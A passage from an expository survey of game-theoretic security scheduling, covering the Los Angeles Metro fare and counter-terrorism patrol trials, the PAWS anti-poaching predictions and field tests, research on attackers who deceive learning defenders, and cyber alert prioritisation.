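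Tambe's group tested two programs with the Los Angeles County Sheriff's Department, which policed the trains at the time. The first was TRUSTS (Tactical Randomization for Urban Security in Transit Systems), and the second was MOPSS (Multi-Operation Patrol Scheduling System).

### A game against every commuter

In *TRUSTS*, Yin, Jiang and colleagues (2012) treat each combination of boarding station, departure time and destination as a separate attacker type. The number of types ranges from 19,559 on the Green line to 46,630 on the Blue line. The model assumes that each rider makes the same trip every day, knows the chance of an inspection and chooses the cheaper of a $1.50 ticket and the expected fine. The real fine could be $200, but officers often let people off with a warning, so the model uses $100. The deterrence threshold is therefore a 1.5% chance of inspection ($1.50/$100).

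The defender maximizes total revenue from tickets and fines. The game is zero-sum because Metro loses whatever a rider saves. Under this objective, a rider who never buys a ticket but pays an average of $1.49 per trip in fines is worth almost as much to Metro as a rider who always buys one.

TRUSTS avoids listing the trillions of possible patrols by giving a probability to each small step, such as riding from one station to the next on a particular train, much as the ferry program CASS does. The first version had two faults. It limited only the average length of a patrol, so it could mix patrols that were too long with very short ones. It also made officers change trains too often. Suppose two teams start at opposite ends of a line with stations A, B and C. They can travel A–B–A and C–B–C, or A–B–C and C–B–A. Both pairs cover the same four train rides, but in the second pair nobody has to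 change trains at B. Yin and colleagues fixed both faults by making the program track when each patrol started and what the officers did last. On each of the four lines they studied, accepting 3% less revenue cut the average number of switches in a four-hour patrol from about 19 or more to below ten.

In simulations, a single team patrolling for four hours a day brought in $1.22 per rider on the Red line and $1.48 on the Green line, out of a possible $1.50. These figures are too optimistic because they are based on a team checking ten passengers a minute. In the first real trials, on the Red line in January 2012, two patrols of almost four hours each made 851 checks, or about 1.8 a minute, which led to 41 citations and three arrests. At that rate, one team reaches about 0.3% of the line's 150,000 daily riders, and someone who never pays can expect to lose 28 cents a trip in fines, which would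 deter hardly anyone under the model's assumptions.

### When an arrest ruins the schedule

An officer who stops to write a citation may miss the next train and be unable to follow the rest of a fixed schedule. *Game-Theoretic Security Patrolling with Dynamic Execution Uncertainty* (Delle Fave, Jiang and colleagues, 2014) reports that this happened in four of five early trials. The TRUSTS schedules included no instructions for what to do next, and officers often abandoned the schedule.

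Delle Fave and colleagues simulated how delays affect six teams patrolling the Red line for three hours. Without delays, 11.2% of riders did better by not paying. When each check had a 5% chance of causing a ten-minute delay, this rose to 74.3% if delayed teams went back to base and to 43.9% if they carried on at random. Revenue fell much less. Teams that returned to base still collected about three-quarters as much as teams with contingency plans. Evasion rose more sharply than revenue fell because many riders are nearly indifferent between paying and evading. A small drop in inspections makes them all switch at once, but each still pays nearly the price of a ticket in fines on average. Real riders do not know the odds precisely enough to switch together, so the simulation probably exaggerates the jump in evasion.

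### A next step from any place and time

To address this, the researchers modeled patrols as a Markov decision process, in which the result of each action depends partly on chance. A patrol's state is its current location and the time. From each state, the officers can check passengers at the station or board a train, and the model gives the probability of each possible next state, including those that follow a delay.

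Suppose an officer at one station should be equally likely to be there or at a second station at the next time step, but one in ten attempts to travel fails. If the officer tosses a fair coin to decide whether to travel, the chance of reaching the second station is only 45%. Setting out with probability 5/9 raises that chance to 50%, since 5/9 × 0.9 = 0.5.

For a whole line, the program solves for w(s, a), the probability that a patrol reaches state s and takes action a there. If T(s, a, s′) is the chance that this action leads to state s′, the patrol makes that move with probability

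x(s, a, s′) = w(s, a) · T(s, a, s′).

The probability of arriving in each state must equal the probability of acting from it. This condition is linear, and since the game is zero-sum, a single linear program finds the best w. The instruction for officers in state s is then to choose action a with probability

w(s, a) / Σ w(s, a′),

where the sum covers every action available there. If 40% of patrols are at a certain station at 9:10, with 30% leaving by train and 10% staying, an officer who is there at 9:10 boards with probability 3/4. It makes no difference whether the officer planned to be there or got there late.

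This shortcut needs payoffs that add up step by step. Fines don't quite do that, because an evader checked twice on one trip pays only once. The program does not account for this, so it slightly overestimates revenue. In simulations, the true revenue was always above 99% of the estimate. A more serious limitation is that each team follows its own plan, so if an arrest holds up one team, no other team takes over its stations. Planning for all the teams jointly would allow this, but the number of states grows exponentially with the number of teams.

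Officers carried the schedule on a phone app. After an interruption, they entered their location and the app showed a new list of actions from there. Nobody knew how long delays would last, so the researchers generated many models with different delays of up to 30 minutes, tested each model's best policy in all the other models, and used the policy with the best worst-case result.

### Twenty-one weekdays on the Blue line

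The main experiment took place in July and August 2013 on the Blue line, which has 22 stations. Each weekday a team of two officers checked fares for up to two hours. They followed the game-theoretic schedule that became part of MOPSS on 11 days (855 minutes in total) and a uniform random schedule on the other ten (765 minutes). Officers received the app's updates with both schedules, and the researchers did not tell them which one they were using.

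Officers could also ask for a change if they thought a scheduled location was useless. They did this on eight of the ten days with the uniform schedule and never with the other schedule. Delle Fave and colleagues therefore describe the baseline as a random schedule improved by officers' knowledge. But officers made only one such change on each of those eight days, so the improvement was modest.

The table gives averages per 30 minutes of patrol. A capture is a warning, a citation or an arrest.

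| | Game-theoretic schedule | Uniform random schedule, adjusted by officers |
|---|---|---|
| Passengers checked | 96.77 | 60.85 |
| Captures | 15.52 | 9.55 |
| Warnings | 10.42 | 6.48 |
| Citations | 5.03 | 3.07 |
| Captures per 100 passengers checked | 16.0 | 15.7 |

The game-theoretic schedule led to 63% more captures. This is much better evidence than anything from the airports or ports, because the experiment involved real offenders and directly compared patrols with similar resources. The contingency plans were also useful. Officers reported 34 delays in 27 hours of patrolling, or one every 48 minutes, and the app gave them a new schedule each time.

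Officers caught about 16 of every 100 people they checked under both schedules (last row of the table), so nearly all the extra captures came from checking more people. The game-theoretic schedule sent officers to busier trains and stations because it took account of passenger numbers, which the uniform schedule ignored. A much simpler schedule that visited stations in proportion to their passenger numbers might have done as well. Delle Fave and colleagues acknowledge that keeping officers at the most crowded places might even have done better in the short run, but say they had no time to test this. They object that riders would eventually learn where the officers were. That is the best argument for randomizing, but the experiment was too short to test it.

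The researchers report that the differences were statistically significant, but they treated each half-hour as an independent observation because it involved different passengers. Half-hours on the same day share the same schedule and the same two officers, who may be quick or slow. The effective sample is therefore closer to 21 days than to 54 half-hours, and the result is less certain than the significance test suggests. The paper also doesn't say that days were randomly assigned to schedules, and it describes the schedule as changing weekly in one passage and the two schedules as alternating daily in another.

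### Catching evaders and deterring them

Like the gun seizures at the airport, captures measure detection rather than deterrence, so a high count is a good sign only if the number of evaders stays the same. It probably did here, since one team working two hours a day for a month was unlikely to change riders' habits. Delle Fave and colleagues acknowledge that riders had too little time to learn the patrol probabilities. The experiment therefore did not test the central idea of a Stackelberg game, that the attacker watches and responds. The researchers proposed a year-long trial to see how riders would react, but noted that security agencies usually avoid long experiments because they interfere with everyday work.

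The captures help to check the model's assumption that the penalty averages $100. Two-thirds of the people caught received only a warning, so even if every citation cost the full $200, the average penalty would have been about $65. This raises the deterrence threshold from 1.5% to 2.3%.

*Testing hot-spots police patrols against no-treatment controls* (Ariel, Sherman and Newton, 2020) reports a trial that measured deterrence on London Underground platforms that police had never patrolled. The researchers randomly assigned patrols to some platforms and left others as controls. Calls to the police fell on the patrolled platforms relative to the controls, even on days when no patrol came, according to CrimeSolutions' *Hot Spots Policing London Underground*. A similar experiment on the Los Angeles Metro could have compared fare evasion between lines by giving them different patrol schedules for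 several months and surveying tickets separately.

A randomized trial of police patrols at bus stops also provides some independent support for unpredictability. It found that patrols deterred little crime if people could predict them, and the researchers advised police to vary both times and places (PERU's *Hotspots policing backfires when offenders know* summarizes the results). This supports random patrols in general, but it gives no reason to prefer probabilities from a game-theoretic model.

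### The counter-terrorism exercise

MOPSS has separate models for fare evaders, terrorists and other criminals because they behave too differently to be types in a single game. *Security Games in the Field* (Delle Fave, Brown and colleagues, 2014) describes a test of the terrorism model in a full-scale exercise at ten stations. The targets in this model are 32 station levels, such as platforms and mezzanines. Because some teams work better together, the model assumed that most had a 70% chance of preventing an attack where they were patrolling, but that one type had no chance alone and a 75% chance alongside another team. The program builds its mixture of rosters by column generation, as ASPEN does for air marshals.

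The exercise involved 80 officers in 14 teams and lasted 12 hours. Each of its three shifts consisted of three hours of patrols and an hour of debriefing. The sheriff's schedulers planned the first shift and MOPSS planned the second, with the same total patrol time. MOPSS also planned the third, which showed that officers could follow its schedules for longer and at busier times. A two-page abstract by the same researchers reports 23 teams and eight hours. The full paper's figure of 14 teams is more reliable because the researchers also entered that number into the program. Eight hours matches the length of the first two shifts.

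Security experts at each station filled in a questionnaire every 30 minutes without knowing who had made the schedule. They rated their agreement with 11 statements about security on a scale from 0 to 6. MOPSS scored higher on average on every statement, but the difference was statistically significant for only four. These were general statements, for example about whether the patrols gave a strong feeling of safety. (In the abstract, which describes 12 statements and a scale from 0 to 5, the human schedule did better on one.)

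The human schedule always ran first, so the officers on the MOPSS shift had the advantage of having already practised for three hours and discussed how it went. Repeating the exercise on another day in the opposite order would have shown how much this mattered. The observers also rated how secure the stations seemed, and nobody tried to get past the patrols. Each method supplied only one roster, so the exercise could not test whether randomizing makes patrols harder to predict.

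The two rosters were fairly similar, each with 24 individual and six joint activities. MOPSS sent the strongest teams to the most important stations and told every team which level to patrol. The human schedulers left the choice of level to the teams, who often ended up on the same one. A dispatcher could correct that with a simple instruction. The clearest advantage of MOPSS was that it saved labour, since the manual schedule took several discussions and a full day's work.

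### Two days against crime

In the third model, thieves and drug dealers wander along the line looking for opportunities instead of planning an attack. They are more likely to go where past crime figures suggest good opportunities and where they expect no police. The resulting schedule concentrated patrols on two high-crime stations and four nearby ones, because criminals might move there to avoid the police.

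Two teams of two officers tested the model's schedules for two hours on each of two days, with each team covering seven stations. They wrote five citations and made two arrests. Delle Fave and colleagues conclude that the model can produce effective schedules, but the trial had no comparison group and very few incidents, so it shows only that officers could follow the schedules.

### What became of the software

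By June 2016 the sheriff's department had finished a trial of a platform from Armorway, a startup that sold software based on this research, and moved to full deployment, according to Route Fifty's *L.A. County Sheriff Is Boosting Metro Security With Prescriptive Analytics* (2016). The article relies on an interview with the company's chief executive and gives no results. Two months later Armorway changed its name to Avata Intelligence and announced that it was expanding beyond security.

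Any use of the software for fare checks probably ended soon afterwards. Westside Today's *Metro Security Inspectors Replaced by Automation* (2017) reported that more than 100 of the sheriff's fare inspectors stopped working on the trains on 1 January 2017. Metro gave the job to its own staff, which it planned to expand from 27 to 189 by April, according to LAist's *Metro takes on fare enforcement from LA County Sheriff's Department*. No public record appears to show that Metro's staff used TRUSTS or MOPSS.

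Citations had been falling for years by then. The Metro Office of the Inspector General's *Metro Transit Security Performance Review* (2018) counted 100,937 in the 2013 fiscal year and 25,218 in 2017, a drop of 75%. It attributed some of the drop to better compliance, partly because Metro had started locking station gates, but much of it to less enforcement. A schedule that catches 63% more evaders per hour cannot make up for a cut of that size in the number of checks. The review also found that many deputies stayed in their patrol cars instead of walking through stations, because Metro tracked how fast they responded to calls. That would leave little use for an app that tells officers which train to board.

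Brotcorne, Escalona and colleagues (2021) continued work on the scheduling problem in *Fare inspection patrols scheduling in transit systems using a Stackelberg game approach*, developing their own model of inspectors and opportunistic passengers. But no independent group seems to have repeated the Blue line experiment, and its main result is still based on 21 days of patrols that the software's developers evaluated themselves.

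## Anti-poaching patrols and attackers who learn

The fare experiments in Los Angeles were too short for riders to learn where officers would be, but poachers have had years to return to the same parks and adapt to the patrols. They also leave behind wire snares that rangers can count. In 2014 Yang, Ford and colleagues introduced PAWS (Protection Assistant for Wildlife Security), which Tambe's group developed with researchers at Queen Elizabeth National Park in Uganda. There and elsewhere, there are far too few rangers for the places they have to watch. Murchison Falls, another Ugandan park, at one point had 60 rangers for several thousand square kilometres.

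In PAWS, the rangers are the defender and each target is a one-kilometre square of parkland. The first versions predicted poachers' choices with a model related to quantal response, the model of error-prone attackers used in Boston. Perrault and colleagues describe this approach as only partly successful on the park's real data. Later versions drop the theory of how poachers choose and use machine learning to find patterns in the rangers' records.

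### How missed snares distort the records

Rangers carry GPS trackers and log what they find in SMART, a program that more than 800 protected areas use. In *Stay Ahead of Poachers*, Xu, Gholami and colleagues (2019) explain how PAWS turns these logs into predictions. For each square and three-month period, PAWS uses the terrain, the animal density and the distance to rivers, roads and villages. It also uses how far rangers walked in the square during the previous period, since those patrols may have scared poachers away. PAWS learns which of these conditions go with signs of poaching.

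Signs of poaching are rare. Rangers found them in 14.3% of the records from Murchison Falls, 4.7% of those from Queen Elizabeth and only 0.36% of those from Srepok Wildlife Sanctuary in Cambodia. A program that always predicted "no poaching" would be right more than 99% of the time in Srepok but would never detect any poaching.

A bigger problem is that poachers hide their snares well. If rangers find a snare, there has been poaching, but if they find nothing, they may have missed it. Suppose poachers set snares in each of two squares in half of all periods. When snares are there, rangers find them 80% of the time in the first square, which they search thoroughly, and 20% of the time in the second, which they hurry through. The records will show poaching in 40% of periods in the first square and 10% in the second. A program trained on these records would rate the first square four times as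 dangerous and send even more patrols there, which would widen the gap.

PAWS reduces this bias by training up to 20 versions of its predictor. Each version's training data includes every find but leaves out reports of "nothing found" from squares where rangers walked less than a certain distance, which varies by version. The program then combines the versions, using the weights that predict best on records held back from training. The method could overcorrect, because the strictest versions' training data includes lightly patrolled squares only when rangers found something there.

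Xu and colleagues measured accuracy by how often the program ranks a square with recorded poaching above one without. Guessing would score 50%. The method raised this figure by about ten percentage points on average, to roughly 70% for Murchison Falls, 72% for Queen Elizabeth and 78% for Srepok. But the records used for scoring also leave out snares that rangers missed, so a correct warning about a square with only missed snares counts as a mistake.

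Ecologists deal with missed sightings more directly, by estimating separately whether something is present and whether a visitor would notice it. If r is the probability that a square contains snares and p is the probability that one visit finds them, then the probability that n visits find nothing is

(1 − r) + r(1 − p)ⁿ.

If a square initially has a 40% chance of containing snares (r = 0.4) and a patrol has a 50% chance of finding snares that are there (p = 0.5), the square still has a 25% chance of containing snares after one patrol finds none and a 14% chance after two find none.

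Kong, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI Against Poaching*, combined this idea with flow matching, a technique from image generation. Their method starts from a simple model's prediction and gradually reshapes it into a risk map of the whole area, so neighbouring squares can influence each other. On an accuracy score with a maximum of 1, it averaged 0.411 for Murchison Falls, compared with 0.384 for the next best method, and 0.205 for Queen Elizabeth, compared with 0.186. The runner-up at Queen Elizabeth was logistic regression, a standard statistical method, which outscored every neural network there except the new one. These results suggest that more powerful models gain little when the data are this scarce.

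### From a risk map to patrol routes

The second part of PAWS plans the patrols. The predictor estimates how likely rangers are to find snares in each square for any given amount of walking. The planner searches for routes that maximize the sum of these probabilities over the whole park, with every patrol starting and ending at its post and fitting the time available. Like the ferry program CASS, it chooses what share of patrols makes each move from one square to the next. Routes are then drawn at random in those proportions.

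Some predictions rest on very little data, so the planner can mark them down. If g is the predicted chance of finding snares and ν is the uncertainty of that prediction, on a scale from 0 to 1, the planner values the square at

g − βgν.

The number β sets how cautious the planner is. With β = 1, a square with a prediction of 0.4 and an uncertainty of 0.8 is worth 0.08. One with a prediction of 0.3 and an uncertainty of 0.2 is worth 0.24, so it gets the patrol. This caution helps rangers find snares now, but it steers them away from the areas they know least about. A poacher who noticed could work there undisturbed without appearing in the records. Xu and colleagues point out that park managers could instead use the same uncertainty figures to send patrols where data are missing.

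Patrol plans that allow for uncertainty reportedly increase the detection of snares by an average of 30%. That figure comes from a calculation rather than from actual patrols, and the calculation scores all plans by the same formula that these plans are designed to maximize.

The planner also scores patrols by the snares rangers find, not the snares poachers decide not to set, so regular patrols that scared everyone away from a square would score nothing there. TRUSTS had a similar fault, as it gave fines the same weight as ticket sales. The planner does not account for poachers who move elsewhere. Kong and colleagues cite several studies in which heavier patrolling reduced poaching in one place but increased it in neighbouring ones.

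Routes drawn on a grid can also cross ground that nobody can walk. Fang, Nguyen and colleagues (*Deploying PAWS*, 2016) worked with the conservation groups Panthera and Rimba to plan routes along ridgelines and other natural paths. Perrault and colleagues report that patrols in Malaysia tried these routes and found several signs of people and animals, but they give no comparison with ordinary patrols.

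### Field tests in Uganda and Cambodia

In the first field test of the predictions, rangers at Queen Elizabeth spent a month in two rarely patrolled areas that the program had flagged as dangerous. They found a poached elephant and more than a dozen snares, including a roll of elephant snares that nobody had set yet (Ford and Kar, 2017). This was more than rangers had found in 91% of earlier months. The test had no comparison areas, so it could not show whether rangers would have found as much in any rarely patrolled part of the park.

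The next test at Queen Elizabeth did compare areas with high and low predicted risk. Rangers visited 27 areas and found ten times as many snares per kilometre in the high-risk ones as in the low-risk ones. Perrault and colleagues say the test lasted eight months, while Gholami, Ford and colleagues (2017), who ran it, say five.

Xu and colleagues then tested three levels of risk at Murchison Falls and Srepok. They chose areas that rangers had seldom patrolled, so that the program could not succeed by repeating old patrol habits, and did not tell the rangers the risk level of each area. In Srepok, 72 rangers in teams of eight covered five three-by-three-kilometre blocks at each level. The table shows the number of patrolled squares where rangers found signs of poaching.

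| Trial | High risk | Medium risk | Low risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Murchison Falls, Nov–Dec 2017 | 6 of 18 | 5 of 21 | 2 of 10 |
| Murchison Falls, Jan–Mar 2018 | 17 of 36 | 7 of 34 | 1 of 13 |
| Srepok, Dec 2018–Jan 2019 | 14 of 42 | 5 of 40 | 0 of 36 |
| Srepok, Feb–Mar 2019 | 7 of 22 | 2 of 25 | none |

The Murchison Falls results are weaker than they look. Over the two trials, rangers walked about 5.0 kilometres in each high-risk square, but only 2.1 in each medium-risk and 2.5 in each low-risk one, and rangers find more snares when they search longer. Per 100 kilometres walked, they found 8.6 squares with poaching in the high-risk areas, 10.4 in the medium-risk areas and 5.2 in the low-risk ones. This measure understates poaching in the high-risk areas, because a square counts only once however long the rangers search it, so the truth probably lies between this measure and the original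 one. Xu and colleagues think the rangers knew by instinct which areas deserved more attention. If so, the rangers already knew part of what the program predicted.

Srepok provides much clearer evidence. In the first trial there, rangers travelled a similar distance at every risk level, between 2.3 and 2.8 kilometres per square, but found poaching in a third of the high-risk squares and none of the low-risk ones. The squares lie in only a few blocks, and one busy poacher can affect several neighbouring squares, so the result is less certain than it would be if the squares were independent. But a gap that large is unlikely to be due to chance, especially since it appeared again in the second trial.

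During the first month in Srepok, rangers removed more than 1,000 snares, compared with the usual 200 or 300. PAWS probably does not explain the whole increase. Rangers found poaching in 32 squares that month, but the test blocks account for only 19 in two months, so much of the haul must have come from elsewhere in the sanctuary. Snares may also have been building up for years in areas that rangers seldom visited.

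All these tests checked predictions. None compared the planner's randomized routes with ordinary patrols or measured whether poaching fell, and no field study from 2023 to 2026 appears to have done so. Kong and colleagues tested their method on records from 2021 or earlier and describe field pilots as a future step. *Improving Community-Participated Patrol for Anti-Poaching* (2024) calculates how to divide rangers and villagers among 21 regions of a tiger reserve in northeast China, but the change in patrols was still a plan. The plan includes a contest in which patrollers search for poaching tools whose locations the organizers know, to measure how many snares patrollers miss.

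### Poachers go back to what worked

When the same attackers return month after month, the contest becomes a repeated Stackelberg security game. In each round the defender commits to a new mixed strategy, the attackers observe it and respond, and the defender uses their attacks to plan the next round. *A Game of Thrones* (Kar, Fang and colleagues, 2015) tested several ways of learning from such attacks, with people recruited online playing the attackers.

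Each participant played a poacher hunting a hippopotamus in a park of 25 squares guarded by nine rangers. The screen showed the payoffs and the probability of a ranger in each square, but not the rangers' positions. The researchers tested each model of poacher behaviour on a separate group of players over five rounds, and an average of 38 people completed all five. The first round always used the cautious maximin schedule. After that, the researchers fitted each model to its group's attacks and used it to compute the next schedule. The experiments used four layouts of 96 animals and took 46 weeks.

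Players who had succeeded chose a similar square in the next round 75% of the time, compared with 52% for those who had failed. Squares count as similar if they have similar coverage, numbers of animals, penalties and distances from the start. The players had little reason to rely on their last result, since the screen already showed them the new odds. Real poachers do not see the odds, so catching an animal gives them useful information, and they may react even more strongly.

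Kar and colleagues built these reactions into a model called SHARP. For each kind of square, it takes

(successes − failures) / (successes + failures)

in every round so far and averages the results. A high average makes the model treat animals there as more tempting to poachers, and guards and distance as less of a deterrent. In one example, a square where every attack had succeeded became about three times as likely to attract an attack, relative to the others, as it would have been without the adjustment. SHARP applies only a quarter of the full adjustment after the first round, because the defender has seen so few responses by then. The share rises to a third, a half and finally the whole.

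SHARP also allows for how people misjudge probabilities. The researchers' first model did not, and it implied that poachers were attracted to guards, because players often chose squares with moderate coverage over unguarded squares with few animals. The best schedule against such poachers is fixed, which would have left some squares unguarded every day.

In the second round, all the other models scored significantly worse than repeating the maximin schedule. In one layout, an older model scored −5.26, compared with −0.18 for maximin and −0.10 for SHARP. In another layout, that model needed all five rounds to make up its early losses, and the two more elaborate models never did. One of those two, the model behind the original PAWS, did worst of all. SHARP did best throughout, although its lead over maximin was sometimes as small as the 0.08 in the first of these layouts.

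Early losses matter because a round in a real park can last for months, and the animals killed during it cannot be recovered. Kar and colleagues add that a change such as a new oil refinery can force the defender to start learning again. A weakness of their comparison is that they tried only one second-round schedule per model in each layout, so a very poor score may partly reflect one unlucky estimate.

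### Teaching the defender a false lesson

SHARP and PAWS both assume that attacks reveal what attackers really want. A patient attacker can exploit this by attacking less attractive targets for a while, so that the defender guards the wrong places. *Imitative Follower Deception in Stackelberg Games* (Gan, Xu and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the problem using an example with a poacher, two areas and one patrol.

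Depending on black-market prices, a successful hunt is worth either 3 to the poacher in area 1 and 1/3 in area 2, or 1 in both areas. The poacher loses 1 if caught. The defender loses 1 if a hunt succeeds, and gains 1 for catching the poacher in area 1 or 0.99 in area 2. The defender doesn't know the current prices, but can work them out by watching the poacher.

If area 1 is the valuable one, the defender's best schedule patrols it 75% of the time. The poacher then averages zero in either area, and the defender averages 0.5. If the areas are worth the same to the poacher, the best schedule splits the patrol evenly and both sides average zero.

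To find out which case applies, the defender can patrol area 1 60% of the time. A poacher who prefers area 1 would still go there and expect 0.6, while one who values both areas equally would go to area 2. The first poacher can imitate the second by going to area 2 and expecting −0.2, a one-time loss of 0.8. The defender then splits the patrol evenly, and the poacher expects 1 from area 1 every time instead of 0. The poacher expects to recover the loss in the first round after the deception, and the defender's average falls from 0.5 to 0.

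A second 2019 paper, *Manipulating a Learning Defender and Ways to Counteract*, by Gan, Guo and colleagues, proves a more general result for security games. An attacker who must keep up the pretence can always do best by leading the defender to the maximin schedule, usually by pretending that the game is zero-sum. The defender could have computed that schedule without watching anyone, so it gains nothing from learning. *Optimally Deceiving a Learning Leader in Stackelberg Games*, by Birmpas, Gan and colleagues (2020), shows that an attacker can always compute a nearly optimal lie of this kind, even when the number of possible payoffs is unlimited.

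The paper's example has one guard and two targets, A and B. The defender loses 1 from a successful attack on either, while the attacker gains 3 at A and 1 at B. Neither side gains or loses anything from a failed attack. The last row of the table adds an attacker who stops pretending once the defender is fooled.

| What the attacker does | Coverage of A and B | Attacker's expected gain | Defender's expected loss |
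|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks honestly | 0.75, 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Pretends A is worth only 1 | 0.5, 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Pretends A is worth 1 and B is worth 3, then strikes A | 0.25, 0.75 | 2.25 | 0.75 |

Maximin also covers each target half the time and limits the expected loss to 0.5. An attacker who keeps up the pretence can therefore erase the defender's gains from learning, but no more. An attacker who suddenly switches can leave the defender worse off than if it had never tried to learn.

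The 2019 papers leave out such switches, partly because they would reveal the lie. But the defender may not discover the lie until the attack that matters has happened. Ahmadi, Blum and colleagues (2026) study this kind of deception in *On the Power of Deception in Repeated Games*, comparing it to a pool shark who plays badly until money is at stake. The deceived player in their paper picks the move that would have worked best against the opponent's past moves. A guard who followed this rule at two gates would stand at the one that had been attacked more often, or at the first gate if they were tied. An attacker could then succeed every time by alternating between the gates, starting with the second, whereas a guard who chose by coin toss would stop half the attacks on average.

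Ahmadi and colleagues prove that finding even a roughly optimal deception against such a learner is NP-hard, including in zero-sum games. This gives the defender little protection, since the attacker in the two-gate example can work out a deception by hand. Ahmadi and colleagues also cite research on learning rules that prevent an opponent from gaining by deception, so a defender that chooses its rule carefully can learn safely.

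None of these papers reports a real attacker who did any of this. Ordinary poachers seem unlikely to, because a poacher who wasted a month on false attacks would bear the whole loss but share the benefit with every other poacher in the park. A single organized attacker, whether a crime syndicate or an AI system, would keep the whole benefit.

### Making honesty pay

Gan, Xu and their co-authors propose that the defender announce in advance which schedule it will use for each kind of attacker it might identify. It can then choose these schedules so that attackers don't gain by lying. In the poacher example, if the poacher appears to value both areas equally, the defender still splits the patrol almost evenly but patrols area 1 very slightly more. A poacher who really values them equally will then go to area 2. An impostor has to go there too, for an expected payoff of −1/3, which is worse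 than the zero he would get by being honest.

This lowers the defender's average payoff by only 0.005 when the poacher really values the areas equally. If both kinds of poacher are equally common, the defender averages 0.2475, compared with 0.25 if no poacher lied and zero if the defender ignored the lying.

The method also requires the defender to have a list of possible attacker types and their probabilities, and the attacker to know and believe the announced policy. It works only while an impostor keeps behaving like the type they are imitating. An impostor who goes to area 1 instead can expect a payoff of almost 1 from that hunt, so the defender must notice the switch quickly and respond.

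Computing the best policy, or even one close to it, is NP-hard in general Stackelberg games. The problem becomes a linear program if the defender may choose at random among several schedules for each type and requires that honesty be every attacker's best option. For security games with a limited list of types, Gan, Guo and their co-authors found a fast, exact method that makes honesty the best option for every attacker. If the list is unlimited or unknown, they suggest making it harder to predict which of several equally good targets the attacker will be steered towards, because a lie works best when the attacker knows this in advance.

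In simulations with randomly generated games, the defender usually lost little by ignoring deception. The loss became large when the researchers always included an attacker type whose interests were exactly opposed to the defender's, because every other type could then benefit from imitating it. Defenders against terrorism can hardly rule out such an attacker, so the larger losses are the relevant result for airports and ports.

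### What a defender gives up by not learning

The zero-sum optimum, which is the maximin schedule, avoids the problem completely because it doesn't use a model of the attacker, so there is none to corrupt. However, the defender can't exploit an attacker's mistakes or preferences. In the example with targets A and B, the defender's expected loss is 0.5, whereas learning from an honest attacker would have cut it to 0.25.

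The defender can compromise by learning but limiting how far the schedule can move. Kar and colleagues cite a technique by McCracken and Bowling that keeps the expected loss within a chosen margin of the guaranteed level. With a margin of 0.05, the defender in this example could raise the coverage of A to 0.55 and lower that of B to 0.45. If the attacker really prefers A, the expected loss falls to 0.45. If that preference was faked, the loss rises to 0.55 at most, compared with the 0.75 that a fully trusting defender risks.

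The right margin depends on how much protection the guarantee provides. At Murchison Falls, 60 rangers spread evenly over some 4,600 squares could occupy only 1.3% of them at any moment. A guarantee based on such thin coverage protects very few animals, and the Srepok results suggest that rangers can use records to decide which areas to skip. Rangers therefore have much to gain from learning and, because the poachers are many and unconnected, fairly little to fear from deception. The reverse is true for police at an airport with eight terminals and one patient enemy. They can cover a large share of the targets without knowing anything about the attacker, and they may see too few attacks to detect deception.

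## Allocating defences across computer networks

A large organization may have thousands of computers and only a few analysts to protect them, so the security games used at airports look like a natural fit for networks. Tambe's group and its collaborators had begun adapting the games to networks by 2012. In 2015, Sinha, Nguyen and colleagues still described the results as potential applications in *From physical security to cybersecurity*, and the 2018 survey by Sinha and colleagues lists no deployed systems for computer networks. The researchers tested their models for alerts, disguises and traffic only in simulations.

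### Which alerts to investigate

Security software raises an alert when it detects something suspicious on a network. Many alerts are false alarms, and an analyst has to investigate each one to tell whether it is real. When hackers attacked the retailer Target in 2013, the software raised alerts, but staff missed them among the others.

In 2017 Schlenker, Xu and colleagues modelled this problem as a game in *Don't Bury your Head in Warnings*, with advice from experts at the US Air Force. The Air Force's systems produce millions of alerts a day. Automatic screening removes most of them, but thousands still need investigating.

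The defender allocates analysts' time to investigating alerts. Each category of alert combines a source system with a severity level. The attacker chooses a system and a method of attack but cannot fully control which alert follows. One method might cause a high-severity alert 80% of the time, a medium one 15% and a low one 5%. The defender commits to a probability of investigating alerts in each category, and the attacker makes a best response. If a category has N alerts and an analyst investigates n of them on average, that analyst has an n/N chance of investigating any one alert. The probability of catching an attack is n/N times the analyst's chance of recognising it.

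Many organizations investigate the most serious alerts from the most important systems first. An attacker who learns this rule can target less important systems without any analyst ever investigating the alerts.

### A thousand alerts and a hundred inspections

Suppose a network produces 1,000 alerts a day and its analysts have time to investigate 100. Critical servers produce 100 of the alerts, and an undetected attack on one of these servers is worth 10 to the attacker. Ordinary computers produce the other 900, and an undetected attack there is worth 6. Every attack triggers one alert, analysts recognise any attack they investigate, and a detected attack is worth nothing.

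| Policy | Critical alerts inspected | Ordinary alerts inspected | Attacker's best expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform random | 10% | 10% | 9.00 |
| Always the critical class | 100% | 0% | 6.00 |
| Weighted random | 43.75% | 6.25% | 5.63 |

The weighted policy makes the two classes equally attractive to an attacker, since 10 × 0.5625 and 6 × 0.9375 both equal 5.625. Under this policy, analysts spend more than half their time on ordinary alerts, although each has only a 1 in 16 chance of inspection.

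The weighted policy lowers the attacker's gain by only 6% compared with always choosing the critical class, because the analysts can inspect too few alerts for a better result. Even if they spent all their time on ordinary alerts, they could inspect only one in nine.

Weighting helps much more when a detected attacker loses a lot. Suppose the loss is 60, perhaps because it took months to gain access to the network. The deterrence thresholds are then 10/70, or 14.3%, for critical alerts and 6/66, or 9.1%, for ordinary ones. Reaching both takes about 96 inspections a day, so the analysts can make every attack unprofitable. If they inspected only critical alerts, the attacker would still gain 6 from attacking an ordinary computer.

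Schlenker and colleagues compared their method with a uniform random policy and with a rule of taking the most serious alerts first. They generated 30 random games with 20 systems, five attack methods and ten analysts. With four types of alert, the defender's average payoff was −7.52 under their method, −9.09 under the priority rule and −9.65 under the random policy. The expected loss was 17% lower than under the priority rule. As in the airport simulations, the researchers scored the policies by the quantity their own method optimizes. They also drew the payoffs at random, so the result doesn't show how much the Air Force would gain. The paper doesn't report that anyone has used the method.

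One practical difficulty resembles the air marshals' problem with loops of flights. An analyst who needs 40% of a shift for each alert has time for 2.5 alerts per shift but can finish only two. The program therefore sets whole-number limits on how many alerts of each type an analyst receives.

### Disguises and decoys

A defender can also mislead attackers about which machines are worth attacking. *Deceiving Cyber Adversaries* (Schlenker, Thakoor and colleagues, 2018) proposes a game in which a network administrator decides how each machine appears to someone scanning the network. The attacker picks an appearance and attacks one of the machines that share it. The defender has a budget for disguises, and not every disguise suits every machine.

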